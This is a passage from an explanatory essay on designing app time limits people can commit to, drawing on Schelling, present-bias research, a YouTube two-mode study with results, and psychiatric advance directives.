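Tightening a limit can be rash too. At one in the morning, disgusted with herself, Ruth might ask for a limit of ten minutes a day, with no override, for a year. Schelling suggests that if people often made contracts too hastily, the law could require them to ratify each one three times, with intervals in between. An app could similarly require Ruth to confirm a long, strict limit on several days before it begins.

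A friend can listen to the reason, which a clock can't. If Ruth's neighbor Tom holds the code, he can open the app for a baby and refuse for a quarrel. Having to ring him at midnight may also put her off. But Tom is in much the same position as the nobleman's wife. He promised Ruth that he would refuse, and she can normally release him from a promise he made to her. They should agree in advance on what counts as a release, such as a request that she repeats at lunch the next day.

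A hard limit sounds alarming partly because it resembles confinement. Schelling points out that an American weight-loss clinic can't legally hold a guest who asks to leave, even if he signed up on the condition that it would. But a locked app leaves Ruth free to read, ring a friend or watch television, so denying her an override for one night is much easier to justify than locking her in. Denying her one for a year is harder to justify, since her circumstances and wishes have time to change. Schelling imagines binding contracts that provide for inspection, so that when someone screams to get out, somebody checks why.

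Another compromise would be to give Ruth one free override a month, to save for a night that matters. Present bias makes this less useful. On an ordinary night, using the override is worth 2.5 to her then. Saving it for a night like the baby's arrival is also worth $0.5 \times (20 - 15) = 2.5$, but only if she is sure that such a night will come and that she will still have the override. If she doubts either, she uses it tonight. O'Donoghue and Rabin found in their model that naive people do enjoyable things too soon, and that foreseeing their own weakness can make them do so even sooner. Ruth, for example, has little reason to save the override if she expects to waste it tomorrow.

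For most people, the best starting point is probably a short delay before they can override the limit that night, with changes to the limit itself taking effect the next day and messages exempt. Someone who finds the delay too weak could choose a hard limit or have a friend help enforce it. Ruth should choose the rule when she sets the limit, and the app should explain it in one sentence. This favors what she wants at breakfast, when she makes the choice, over what she wants at midnight. But people can only ask for help with a future temptation in advance, and at midnight Ruth can still change the limit for later nights.

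### When leaving costs nothing

Lukoff and colleagues tested an arrangement with no barrier, using a two-mode Android app they built for watching YouTube videos. Explore mode opened on an endless list of popular videos, played the next one automatically, and added the word "viral" to every search. Focus mode opened on a search bar, hid recommendations unless the user turned them on, and had no autoplay or related videos.

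Forty-six American YouTube users, who all wanted to change how they used the site, spent a week with each mode. In the third week they used a version called Switch, which let them move between the two modes at any time. After using the app, they rated how much in control they felt, how satisfied they were, and how well the session supported their personal goals. The ratings below are medians on a seven-point scale.

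| | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Support for personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes in the app that week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

Focus and Switch both scored significantly higher than Explore on all three ratings. Switch scored significantly higher than Focus only on satisfaction. The researchers didn't test the differences in minutes for significance, but people evidently didn't need to watch less to feel better about their viewing.

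Participants switched modes a median of 8.5 times that week, and many of the switches weren't lapses. Some people searched for a particular video in Focus, watched it, then turned on Explore to see related ones. One used Focus for tasks like repairing a flat tire and Explore for entertainment. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), an earlier study by much of the same team, found that people wanted more control when they had something specific in mind but were happy to let the app take over when they wanted to relax. People who switch for these reasons are more like Schelling's guest who wants a television in his room than the one who asks for it to be removed.

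Lukoff and colleagues admit that a commitment anyone can leave without penalty sounds paradoxical. They think Switch worked because people could begin without seeing the distractions, and avoiding temptation is easier than resisting it. Ruth's app could do the same by opening on her friends' posts after half past eleven, with the recommended feed one tap away. If she only wanted to see the baby, she might never reach the quarrels.

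The study is weaker evidence about what happens when she does want the quarrels. The app's recommendations weren't personalized, so Explore was probably less tempting than YouTube, and the researchers had deliberately made its search results worse. Everyone used Switch last, which may have affected the ratings. Participants could also keep using YouTube itself, and the researchers didn't track that use. They had reported watching a median of 87 minutes a day in YouTube's mobile app, compared with 15 to 21 minutes a day in the test app, so they may have faced much of their temptation outside the test app. Nobody in the study set a limit in the morning and then asked to lift it at midnight.

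### A precedent from psychiatry

Medicine has dealt with a much more serious version of Ruth's problem. Schelling describes a proposal to let a psychiatric patient authorize a doctor to commit her to a hospital during a later episode of illness, even if she refused at the time. Psychiatric advance directives, in which people record their wishes about future treatment, can include such instructions where the law allows.

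Suppose a man's manic episodes usually begin with three nights without sleep and a series of large purchases. While well, he writes down these signs and the treatment he wants when they appear. During the next episode, he says he has never felt better and withdraws his consent. His refusal may be a symptom of the illness he was preparing for. Or he may have learned that the drug damaged his kidneys last time, or decided over several calm months that the treatment is worse than the episodes. The same three explanations were possible in Ruth's case, but far more is at stake here.

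The main objection is that a directive can let other people confine and treat someone who is refusing, when his refusal may be the wish that deserves respect. Schelling cites the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, whose analysis shows that even an arrangement that seemed best for such patients could conflict with broader constitutional principles. One common safeguard is to let the directive override a refusal only if the patient has lost the capacity to make the decision. Clinicians then have to judge whether he can understand and weigh his options, not whether he is choosing wisely.

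Ruth at midnight would pass that test easily. She is tired and tempted, but she understands the consequences of staying on for another hour. So a platform can't justify holding her to a limit by claiming that she is unable to decide. Its only justification is her earlier request. That is enough to keep an app closed for a night, but not after she has calmly asked, on two or three different days, to end the limit.
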